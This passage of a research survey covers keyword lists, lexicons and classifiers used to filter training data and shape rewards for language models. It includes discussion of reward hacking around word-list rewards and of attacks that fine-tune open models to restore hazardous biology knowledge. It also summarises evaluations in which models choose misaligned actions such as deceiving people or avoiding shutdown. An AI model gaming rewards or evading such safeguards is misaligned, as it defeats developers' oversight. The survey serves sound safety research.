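A keyword list is good at removing names, dates and slogans, and it is easy to impose because an official can demand 10,000 entries and count them. Removing an unwelcome opinion expressed in ordinary words requires a classifier, which takes less skill to build as language models improve. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese censors still leave ambiguous cases to people, partly because internet users' coded language is hard to decode.

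A list would also be easier for outsiders to inspect, but neither Chinese document requires a company to publish its keyword library. The Measures require companies to explain their training data to inspectors, who must keep trade and state secrets confidential. This means mainly the government can inspect these libraries, whereas outsiders were able to audit C4's blocklist.

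## Word lists and moral lexicons in fine-tuning and rewards, 2019 to 2026

The keyword libraries in the Chinese standards check a chatbot's reply after the model has written it. A developer can also use a list to block listed words while the model is writing, or to reward the model during fine-tuning for avoiding them. Researchers have tried both methods with lists of insults and obscenities. A few students have tried using a moral lexicon to steer game-playing programs, with poor results. Lexicons have worked better for measuring what reward models prefer.

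### Blocking words while the model writes

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The program can block a word by setting the word's probability to zero before the draw. This takes almost no computing power and leaves the model unchanged.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, stopped GPT-2 from producing words on the Shutterstock list and compared this method with four others. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, equal numbers from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. GPT-2 then wrote 25 continuations of each first half, and Perspective scored them.

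Two of the other methods trained GPT-2 further. One used only non-toxic web pages. The other labelled each page with a toxic or non-toxic marker, and the team then put the non-toxic marker in front of each prompt. Vocabulary shifting learned how strongly each token was associated with toxic text and made the less toxic tokens more likely, in effect using a lexicon with learned weights. The last method, PPLM, steers the model by using a classifier to adjust its activations. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

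| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Non-toxic marker | 84% | 44% |
| Word list | 81% | 43% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic pages | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

The word list lowered the figures by only seven and five percentage points. Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors rely heavily on swear words, so the test should have favoured the list. GPT-2 evidently still produced many unlisted words that Perspective scored as toxic. Giving every token a learned weight helped little more than the list.

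PPLM's lead is less certain than it looks. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so the team drew only ten continuations per prompt and used a tenth of the prompts. With fewer continuations per prompt, PPLM had fewer chances to fail. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, a failure rate of 49 percent in ten attempts would become 81 percent in 25, the same as the word list's. The risk varies between prompts, so the true figure would be lower. The further training had no such advantage and still did far better than the word list.

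Some harmless prompts led every model to write something toxic. These prompts often ended with an opening quotation mark or with a phrase such as "full of", which people on the web tend to complete with an obscenity. Blocking the obscenity removes one ending, but the model still has to finish the same hostile sentence. The block also applies to harmless sentences, so the model could not write "sex" in an answer about a medical trial.

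### A reward made from two lists of adjectives

Blocking works only while the blocking program is running, and anyone with a copy of the model can run the model without it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with a very simple reward based on lists of toxic and non-toxic adjectives.

They started with Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and trained it to complete 250 sentence openings of the form "The … is". Each opening appeared once with a toxic adjective and once with a non-toxic one, so the model learned to produce both. They then fine-tuned it with these rewards:

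| Listed adjectives in the text | Reward |
|---|---|
| Non-toxic only | +0.5 |
| Toxic only | −0.5 |
| Both | −0.3 |
| Neither | 0 |

The program added a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2 whenever it found a listed adjective, to discourage the model from settling on a single safe answer.

Before this stage, the model's 500 completions included 151 toxic adjectives, 217 non-toxic ones and 132 words on neither list, most of which it had made up. Afterwards, there were no toxic adjectives, 499 non-toxic ones and one unlisted word. The model had therefore learned to do almost exactly what the reward specified, at least on the training prompts. This stage also reduced the number of different non-toxic adjectives from 50 to 31, despite the random amounts.

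Joselowitz and colleagues chose such a simple reward because they were testing a method for inferring a hidden reward from a model's output and needed to know the right answer. Their reconstructed reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 75 percent precision and 90 percent recall. Outsiders who see only a model's replies can thus recover a rough copy of a very simple reward, but they would have the exact reward if the developer published the two lists and the scoring rule.

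### How a model can score well and keep the meaning

A reward based on a word list depends only on the listed words in a reply. Under the rule above, "You are stupid" would lose half a point if "stupid" were on the toxic list. "People like you should leave the thinking to others" would lose nothing, and "It would be pleasant if you never spoke again" would gain half a point.

The mathematics of fine-tuning shows why training doesn't correct this. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best possible result under both is a model in which

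new chance of a reply = old chance × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities of all replies to a prompt add up to 1. If two replies have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. A reward that scores a kind reply and a politely worded insult equally therefore can't make the kind reply more likely relative to the insult.

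The table applies the formula, with β = 3, to a hypothetical model that insults people half the time. The reward is −1 for a reply that contains a listed word and 0 for any other reply.

| Kind of reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insult with a listed word | 40% | 3% |
| Insult in other words | 10% | 16% |
| Kind reply | 50% | 81% |

The reward reduces insults from 50 to 19 percent of replies. But insults that use words not on the list become more common, and increasing β would raise their share slightly, to 17 percent. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it rise from −0.40 to −0.03 and might conclude that the problem was almost solved.

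The replies in the adjective experiment were so short that replacing "horrible" with "pleasant" reversed their meaning. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model keeps its meaning while changing its words. The reward would instead encourage a different failure, in which a model describes things falsely, for example by calling a famine pleasant.

It is harder, but still possible, to raise a trained classifier's reward by swapping words. For their larger experiments, Joselowitz and colleagues trained a classifier on online comments. When they deleted the obscene part of one comment, its reward rose from −3.23 to 2.26, although the remaining text was still an insult to "wikipedia editing geeks".

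Some developers of open models have also used phrase lists to remove chat examples in which a model moralises, then fine-tuned on the rest.

### A moral lexicon in text adventure games

A moral lexicon covers good conduct as well as bad, so it might seem better suited to a reward than a list of insults. In 2023, students at TU Delft, a technical university in the Netherlands, tried a reward based on a moral lexicon in text adventure games, where the player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "take coat".

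The games came from *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a test of whether game-playing programs behave morally. The Jiminy Cricket collection contains 25 games by Infocom, a leading publisher of the 1980s. A team spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every event that was morally good or bad, with a severity from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3 and theft 2. The games often reward bad behaviour. When human experts played for the maximum score, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

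Five bachelor's students worked on the Delft project, and three of their theses describe their work with the MoralStrength lexicon. The students wanted to replace the single scale from good to bad with the five moral foundations, so they needed a program that could score a command on each foundation. The two candidates were MoralStrength and an unfinished BERT classifier that a master's student was training on tweets.

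Timmerman's thesis *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2023), which has the same title as the original paper, tested MoralStrength and the BERT classifier on the commands needed to finish the games. These included 465 actions that the Jiminy Cricket team had marked as morally good or bad. MoralStrength recognised ten of them (2.2 percent), and the BERT classifier recognised one. *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text* (2023), by fellow student Lubbers, found no rewording that made the classifier mark killing a troll as immoral. It also found that adding a full stop could change how the classifier labelled a sentence.

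The lexicon failed partly because commands are short and use ordinary words. "Take coat" is theft if the coat belongs to someone else, but "take" has no moral meaning by itself. In other cases the harm comes from the outcome. Jiminy Cricket labels "light candles with match" as bad in one game because it causes an explosion that kills the player, which no program could infer from the command alone.

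Longer descriptions gave the lexicon more words to match. De Leeuw (2023), in *NLP and reinforcement learning to generate morally aligned text*, ran MoralStrength on sentences describing the marked actions in *Suspect*, a murder mystery game set at a party. It found moral content in 31.6 percent of them. It missed "You try to pet the dog" and "You slap someone" because the lexicon has no entry for "pet" or "slap". It did worst on authority, which the students found in 48.7 percent of the sentences and MoralStrength in 1.7 percent.

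De Leeuw could trace each mistake to a word. "Kill" gave an attack on a dog the maximum score for harm, and "wash" apparently gave washing one's hands the maximum score for purity. Defenders of lexicons value this transparency, which shows how one might repair the list. But adding "slap" to the list would not fix the errors involving "take". MoralStrength, like the eMFD, ignores context. Lubbers notes that it scores "Killing is bad" as immoral.

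The students therefore scored the actions in *Suspect* by hand. They gave each action five numbers from −3 to 3, one per foundation. Trying to break a lock, for example, scored −2 for fairness and −2 for authority. They divided the work, compared their scores and argued over the many actions they had read differently.

### What the Delft programs did with the scores

The game-playing program uses GPT-2 to suggest commands and a second network to estimate how many points each will eventually bring. Timmerman added the moral scores to that estimate:

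new value = expected points + w × (w_1·q_1 + … + w_5·q_5)

The q's are an action's scores for the five foundations, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The weights w_1 to w_5 set how much each foundation counts, and w sets how much morality counts relative to points.

Even scores made by hand led to odd behaviour. A program that always chose the command with the highest value and weighted the foundations equally did almost nothing immoral but made no progress in the game. A version that counted only care kept dancing with another guest, because the students had scored dancing as a small act of care. A version that counted only loyalty typed "enter phone" 60 times in a row and hurt its head each time, because hurting oneself didn't count as disloyal. Lubbers set the moral weight at 100,000 and found that most such programs got stuck almost at once. The theses ran each setting only once or twice,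 so small differences in their results mean little.

De Leeuw used MoralStrength to steer the program in *Suspect*. At a moral weight of 10, the program took fewer immoral actions with the lexicon than with the hand-made scores and made about the same progress. At a weight of 43, it took more immoral actions with the lexicon and made less progress. De Leeuw concluded that other parts of the system affected the results too much for a fair comparison.

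None of this quite tests a lexicon as a reward. Timmerman points out that the moral score changed which command the program chose, but the network still learned only from the game's points. Training the network on a moral reward would have taught it to predict trouble several moves ahead.

These theses seem to be nearly all the published work on using moral lexicons as rewards. They cover one lexicon, and their work in games covers only one game. The overview of moral reward modelling in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) doesn't mention lexicons, and all the approaches it lists depend on human labels or on language models that imitate those labels.

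### Trained scorers in the same games

Hendrycks and colleagues had already shown that a trained model could flag immoral commands fairly well. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on short everyday scenarios that people had judged right or wrong. If the model's immorality score for a command passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the command's value, which in effect banned it.

This cut the average severity-weighted count of immoral actions across the 25 games from 3.13 to 1.90 per game session, a 39 percent reduction. (One passage of the paper gives 64 percent, which doesn't match its results.) Progress hardly changed, falling from 3.68 to 3.64 percent of the available points. In *Suspect*, the count fell from 5.62 to 2.43.

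The scorer was right on only 63.4 percent of a hard set of moral questions. When the team used their own annotations instead of its verdicts, the count fell to 0.13, so most of the remaining immoral actions were due to the scorer's errors. A lexicon that recognised 2 percent of such actions could have prevented very few. Timmerman suggests that RoBERTa did better because its training scenarios were more general than tweets, and because judging an action right or wrong is easier than naming the foundation involved.

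The team also tried a moral reward, subtracting 0.5 from the points for each immoral action. Even with perfect annotations, this lowered the count only to 1.26, compared with 0.13 for the ban. A ban stops an action before it happens, whereas a program that learns from rewards has to commit the act and lose points, perhaps many times, before it learns to avoid it. Rewards do have one advantage that would help with the exploding candles. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the scorer can take into account what an action led to.

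Later work kept the trained scorers and divided morality into finer categories. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) steers programs that have already learned to play, using separate controls for different kinds of behaviour, and tests them on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games. Sagar's *Patronus* (2026), a Delft master's thesis with two of the same supervisors, returned to the five foundations. It used a language model, Qwen3-14B, to assign foundations to the actions that the Jiminy Cricket team had marked, a task that MoralStrength and the BERT classifier could not do.

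Sagar checked 150 of the model's verdicts, fully agreed with 70.7 percent and found 19.3 percent entirely wrong. In one game, *Enchanter*, the model labelled warnings about dangerous places as acts of care by the player, so a program could earn credit for walking towards quicksand. Across five games, a program steered by these labels had about a third as much vice per percentage point of progress as an unsteered one. This comparison favours the method, because the same labels both steered the program and graded it. The method also relied on human annotators to find the morally relevant actions, whereas RoBERTa had to find them without that help.

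### Measuring what reward models prefer

Lexicons have been more useful for examining rewards than for producing them. Developers usually build a reward model by further training a finished language model on pairs of replies, labeled to show which reply people preferred. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used two lexicons to test whether a reward model keeps preferences from the language model it started as.

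In an earlier study, Christian and others gave reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in the vocabulary as the answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. Another, which the same developer built on Meta's Llama using the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

To check whether the finding held more widely, the team tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. They wrote 27 versions of the question about the best thing and 27 about the worst, varying the adjective, the ending and the request for a single word. Scoring a whole vocabulary on 54 prompts would have taken too long, so they scored only words from the lexicons.

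Psychologists published one of the lexicons, the Big Two, in 2019. It covers agency, meaning a person's own goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). Many of its entries are stems such as `win*`, which would also match "winter", so the team wrote out sensible endings by hand. They used 263 words from this lexicon and 2,040 virtue words from MFD 2.0. For each model and prompt, they ranked the words by reward and found the median rank in each category. The table shows which family of reward models ranked each category higher.

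| Category | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

The questions about the worst thing are a useful check, because a model that values communion should rank "friendship" high as the best thing and low as the worst. The results for agency, communion and care fit this pattern, but for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family of models ranked the words higher for both questions. Those models may favour such words whatever the question.

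For agency and communion, the differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values, and psychologists regard about 0.5 as medium. The families overlap a good deal, since if the ranks followed a bell curve, a random result from the higher family would rank above one from the lower family about 61 percent of the time.

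The preferences are also relative, since both groups of models put communion ahead of agency. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models on which the reward models were built. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the Big Two. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. The preference data for the reward models can't have caused it in these language models.

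They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. By the formula for fine-tuning given earlier, one can treat any model as a fine-tuned version of another and work backwards to the reward that would have produced it. For each token, this is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities, apart from a constant. The trouble is that tokens neither model would ever write can have enormous ratios, so the team weighted each one by its average probability:

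score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. Suppose "Freedom" has a p of 0.1 and a q of 0.5, while a junk token has a p of one in a trillion and a q of one in a hundred million. The junk token has the larger log ratio, 9.2 compared with 1.6. After weighting, "Freedom" scores 0.48 and the junk token scores almost zero.

On the question about the greatest thing, the real score was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The team scored every token that the two vocabularies share, so this result doesn't depend on a lexicon.

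To test whether the score could detect a change in values, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to give ten words from the authority list in MFD 2.0, including "obedience", "tradition" and "duty", as answers to questions about the best thing. The fine-tuned model answered each of the nine held-out questions with one of the ten words. When the team compared it with the original model, those ten words ranked highest, and the authority list was the only category in the lexicon with a score above zero.

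The check shows that the method can find a strong preference for particular words. It doesn't show that a model with this preference would defer to authority in a conversation, or that the lexicon's authority words are the right ones. The team planted words from the same list it then used to search for them.

Preference training reduced the inherited difference slowly. When the team trained its own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, the gap narrowed early and then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds of training. Bringing the two families close together took about 100,000 preference pairs, which did not close the gap with a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the link to pretraining with a different method. It found separate directions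 for the moral foundations in models' internal activations. These directions emerged in pretraining and changed only selectively afterwards.

The lexicons worked better here than in *Suspect*. Each answer was a single word, with no surrounding sentence to change its meaning. The result also came from many words and prompts, and both families were given the same words. Lexicons work best under these conditions. When a lexicon scores a single action, one missing or misleading entry can determine the whole reward.

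A developer could easily use the same test to compare two reward models before choosing one, but it would not show how a chatbot trained with either would behave. Christian and colleagues expect the difference between reward models to carry over to the chatbots trained with them, since fine-tuning favours the highest-scoring replies. They did not fine-tune a chatbot to check this, and real replies are much longer than the one-word replies in the test.

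## Blocklists for dangerous knowledge and for text about AI, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used word lists to keep two kinds of text out of pretraining data: biology that might help someone make a weapon, and writing about AI systems that turn against people. Word lists should detect specialist knowledge more reliably than abuse, because it is hard to explain a laboratory method without technical terms, while people can insult each other in everyday words.

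A filter for weapons knowledge that misses a page may let the model learn exactly what the developer wanted to keep from it, which is more serious than the little extra swearing an obscenity filter lets in when it misses one. The researchers therefore accepted wrongly flagging many harmless pages to avoid missing a few dangerous ones.

### A blocklist of biology terms

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 project by EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute, studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Developers can train such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but users can usually undo that with a few hundred steps of further training. The team wanted to know whether protection would last longer if the model had never read the dangerous material.

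The team used WMDP-Bio as a safer substitute for weapons knowledge. It is a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Its makers also collected 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. The team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and then check whether each term, on its own, suggested a biological risk. They kept a term only if papers on the sensitive subjects accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences in a larger set of biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, about 15 times as many as Shutterstock's English list of obscenities.

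In the stricter version of the filter, the program dropped every document with at least two of these terms. In the other version, it sent those documents to ModernBERT, which the team had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, and dropped only the ones that scored above a threshold. ModernBERT can process only a limited length of text at once, so the program split long documents into chunks and dropped the whole document if any chunk scored too high. Long documents therefore had more chances to fail at this stage, and they also had more room to contain two of the terms.

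### How much ordinary text the list flagged

The list flagged 8.42 percent of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36 percent of the documents for annealing, a final stage of training on a smaller, better-chosen mixture. When ModernBERT checked the flagged annealing documents, the share removed fell to 4.96 percent.

On EleutherAI's test documents, the list had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 percent. The test does not show how many dangerous web pages the list would miss. Most of the target documents were papers from the same collection that had supplied the list's terms, or rewritten versions of those papers. The other 1,027 were web pages that the team had found by labelling pages the list had already flagged, so the list could not have missed them.

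Precision on the web was probably much lower than 44 percent, because over a third of the test documents were on target. The team also tried ModernBERT with a threshold of 0.5, removing only documents with a predicted probability above 50 percent of being on target. That removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, about one in nine of those the list had flagged. If the classifier is roughly right, the list's precision on web pages was about 11 percent.

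For its main experiments the team set the threshold at 0.0105, so a document passed only if ModernBERT scored it as almost certainly harmless. The two stages together still removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic had cut short, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Non-technical writing about the pandemic was a common false positive. The remaining training text therefore contained less about how COVID affected sport, trade and daily life, subjects that the study's benchmarks hardly test.

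### What the filtered models knew

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, repeating some of the remaining text to make up for what the filter had removed. The table shows the models' scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25 percent, and their average scores across four tests of general knowledge and language. In the version without options, the prompt contains only the question, and the program checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability.

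| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, no options shown | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

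With every filter, the model scored close to chance when it could not see the answer options. Its multiple-choice scores stayed higher, perhaps because a model can sometimes pick the right answer without knowing any biology. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. The team had removed 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

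Using the list alone lowered the general average by half a point and the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions that includes some biology, by 1.7 points. Models whose filter included the classifier scored above the unfiltered model. This is weak evidence that filtering helps, because nearly all of the largest gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The team trained each version only once, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

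Models had about the same amount of hazardous knowledge whether their data was filtered with the list alone or with the list and a classifier. Adding the classifier kept more text, because it cleared nearly half of the annealing documents that the list had flagged. When the team used the classifier in annealing, they also replaced the removed documents with these cleared documents, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

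### Teaching the knowledge back

To imitate an attacker, the team then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that its internal activations become scrambled on dangerous topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

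An attacker who can run 100 steps of training can probably run 10,000. EleutherAI suggests that collecting the right training text would be harder, since making the WMDP papers and tests cost over $200,000.

Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. The filtered models could answer questions about a biology paper well when given its abstract, so a model with a search tool might not need to have learned the facts in training. Circuit breaking blocked such answers, which is a reason to use both methods. An attack that combined further training with text in the prompt defeated every defence the team tried.

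These results seem to conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that some toxic text in pretraining made a model easier to correct. EleutherAI's explanation is that models learn precise facts from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request, and it can do either with words it learned elsewhere. If this is right, a blocklist should work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour.

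### Removing text about AI that misbehaves

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to try to change how models behave. They suspected that models learn from the web how an AI is expected to act. If much of the web's writing about AI describes machines that lie or seize power, a model told it is an AI assistant might do the same. To test this, they tried to remove most writing about AI from the training data, including nearly all writing that portrayed AI negatively.

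The list, written by hand, has 685 entries in nine categories. Any one of 221 entries was enough to remove a document. These included fictional villains such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical terms. The other 464 entries counted only in combination. A document was removed if it contained both one of 128 terms for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and one of 336 words with bad associations, such as "kills".

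The two words could be anywhere in the document, which makes this rule especially hard on long texts. Suppose a fraction a of all words are entity terms and a fraction b are negative words, both very small. In a short text of n words, the chance of finding both is roughly

(n × a) × (n × b) = n² × a × b

if the two kinds of word occur independently. Doubling the length of a short text therefore quadruples its chance of removal, whereas under C4's one-match rule the chance only doubles. A novel that mentions a robot in one chapter and a killing in another would almost certainly go.

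To tune the list, the team labelled 529 documents, of which 230 described AI or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than a tenth of the training data. The final list caught all 230 and flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining text and 7.88 percent of the text for midtraining, a later stage much like annealing. This is weak evidence of how much of such text the list would catch on the web, because the team had found many of the labelled documents by looking for science-fiction terms or on sites about AI safety, and they adjusted the list to fit the labelled documents.

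The list also caught a lot of writing on software, biology, ecology and military affairs. The word "transformer" was enough on its own to flag a text, although it can mean a piece of electrical equipment as well as the neural network design behind language models. "Goals" counted as a negative word, so the filter could also remove a report on a football match between robots. Tice and colleagues say that such a filter is probably unsuitable for training a real product. They wanted to know whether text about AI affects a model's behaviour at all, so false alarms mattered less.

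### How the models behaved

The team tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety, one set from articles and podcasts and the other from a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it would help the AI gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown.

The team also trained comparison models on text that included about 1 percent synthetic documents. In some of these documents an AI behaved badly, and in others it considered the bad option but chose the good one. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows results for models after post-training (here, fine-tuning on conversations and on people's preferences), with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

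| Training text | Articles | Textbook | Articles, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% | 7% |

The filter reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other. Some of this reduction may come from how the models handle multiple-choice questions, because the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to pick an option by its position. The team averaged results over both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent, whatever its disposition.

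After post-training, the filter's advantage on the article questions shrank to six points. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI worked far better and did not require deciding which pages to delete. These documents described the same situations as the article questions, which made those questions easier, but the effect was just as clear on the textbook questions, for which the team wrote no documents. In models trained on these documents, filtering improved scores by only a few points.

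The third row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the case for filtering. After post-training, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on filtered data. Tice and colleagues connect this result with Li and colleagues' finding about toxic text. However, adding such text doesn't reliably reduce misalignment. When the team added the same kind of text only in midtraining, the model chose the misaligned action 42 percent of the time after the same post-training.

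Before post-training, the filtered model also scored higher than the unfiltered model for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy on a personality test. The team thinks its training data contained too little about AI systems for it to learn how one should answer, so its choices were closer to random. Post-training removed most of these differences.

### Using a list to select text

Developers can also use a keyword list to select text to keep. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, describe how Cisco, a network equipment company, collected web text to teach a model about cybersecurity. Cisco began with a list of about 800 terms and acronyms and treated any page containing at least one as relevant. This method was fast and missed few relevant pages, but it let in many pages on other subjects.

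They then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite label 26,000 documents, half of them about cybersecurity, and trained a small classifier on the labels. The classifier did significantly better than the list on documents held back for testing, with an F1 of 0.924. The whole pipeline, which also extracted plain text from web pages and removed duplicates, reduced four tebibytes of raw data to about 25 gibibytes.

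When a filter selects pages to keep instead of pages to remove, a false match adds an irrelevant page and a miss loses a useful one. In this project a miss could lose more than one page, because the crawler followed links only from pages that passed the relevance filter.

Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe the next version of the model in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. They combined keyword rules with ModernBERT to estimate the share of cybersecurity prompts in public fine-tuning datasets, which ranged from 0.20 to 1.79 percent depending on the dataset. These estimates are probably too low if many security questions contain none of the keywords, as when a user asks why a stranger can read their email.

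### Filtering tokens instead of pages

A page can contain one dangerous sentence and still pass a list that requires two matches. Rathi and Radford avoided this problem by filtering individual tokens. They tested the filter on medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared the computation used to train a filtered model with the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model used about 30 times as much computation when they filtered whole documents, and over 7,000 times as much when they replaced medical tokens with a blank marker.

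The comparison suggests that a document filter leaves a good deal of knowledge behind even when it classifies documents accurately, since the document classifier had an F1 of 0.941 on the test set. Both filters used trained classifiers, so the comparison does not test a word list.

One of their experiments supports accepting false alarms. They lowered the token classifier's threshold so that it caught more medical text but also removed more ordinary text. Larger models could relearn the ordinary material from the remaining text, but could learn much less medicine from it. Performance on non-medical text still fell, so the method suits developers who have text and computing power to spare.

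Another experiment suggests that deleting whole documents can make it harder to teach a model to refuse questions on a dangerous subject, because the model has to recognise the subject to refuse them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

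The two projects also differ on how much protection document filtering gives against retraining. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only about 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, a method for making a finished model forget a subject. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much as undoing RMU. EleutherAI found a more than tenfold advantage from filtering documents alone, but it compared its filter with different safeguards, used larger models and measured success differently.

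### When a list should come before a classifier

When a list decides which documents go to a classifier, the average cost of checking a document is

cost = c_list + s × c_classifier

where s is the share of documents that the list flags. The price of this saving is a ceiling on recall, since the two stages together cannot catch more than the list does alone.

In EleutherAI's project, building and running both stages throughout training took 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train a model, or 0.61 percent when pretraining used only the list. These figures exclude searching with the list, which took very little computation. Generating synthetic documents to train the classifier accounted for about half of the 0.83 percent.

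Running ModernBERT on the flagged pretraining documents took 0.22 percent of the training computation. The list had flagged 8.42 percent of the documents, so running the classifier on all of them would have taken at most about 2.6 percent, and probably less, because flagged documents tend to be long. The list therefore saved no more than about 2.4 percent of the training computation. It may have saved more in practice, because the filtering evidently used the hardware inefficiently. The filtering run occupied 80 graphics processors for a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training a model, which is a far larger share than 0.22 percent.

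The computation the classifier needs depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model being trained. For a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, checking every document would take about a quarter of one percent of the training computation. A developer of such a model has little reason to accept a list's misses to avoid running a small classifier. A list is more useful for choosing which documents a large language model will check, since running that model on a whole corpus may take too much computation.

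How much a blocklist can catch also depends on the subject. The profanity lists that Sood and colleagues tested missed most of the profanity, so a classifier that checked only the text they flagged would have missed it too. Biology papers use specialist terms so consistently that a list can catch a much larger share of them. Whether to add a classifier depends on the value of the flagged text. A developer who doesn't need the model to know much biology could drop all the flagged text, while one building a tool for scientists would want a classifier to recover the harmless papers.

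A developer can also measure what the list misses by running the classifier on a random sample of the documents the list let through. In EleutherAI's pretraining data, the list let through about 375 million documents. If one in a thousand were about the targeted subject, the list would have missed 375,000. The list caught about 3.9 million by the classifier's stricter count, so its true recall would be about 91 percent instead of 98 percent.

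## Lists, classifiers and guard models tested on the same text, 2025 to 2026

A word list tested on tweets is hard to compare with a classifier tested on web pages. Two audits avoided this problem by running several tools on the same sentences from Common Crawl, to find out whether the tools remove text about some groups of people more often than text about others. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed developers' technical reports and tested seven filters on sentences that name well-known people. In 2026, Stranisci and colleagues compared four filters with three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a chatbot's prompts and replies are safe.

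### Seven filters and the people they remove

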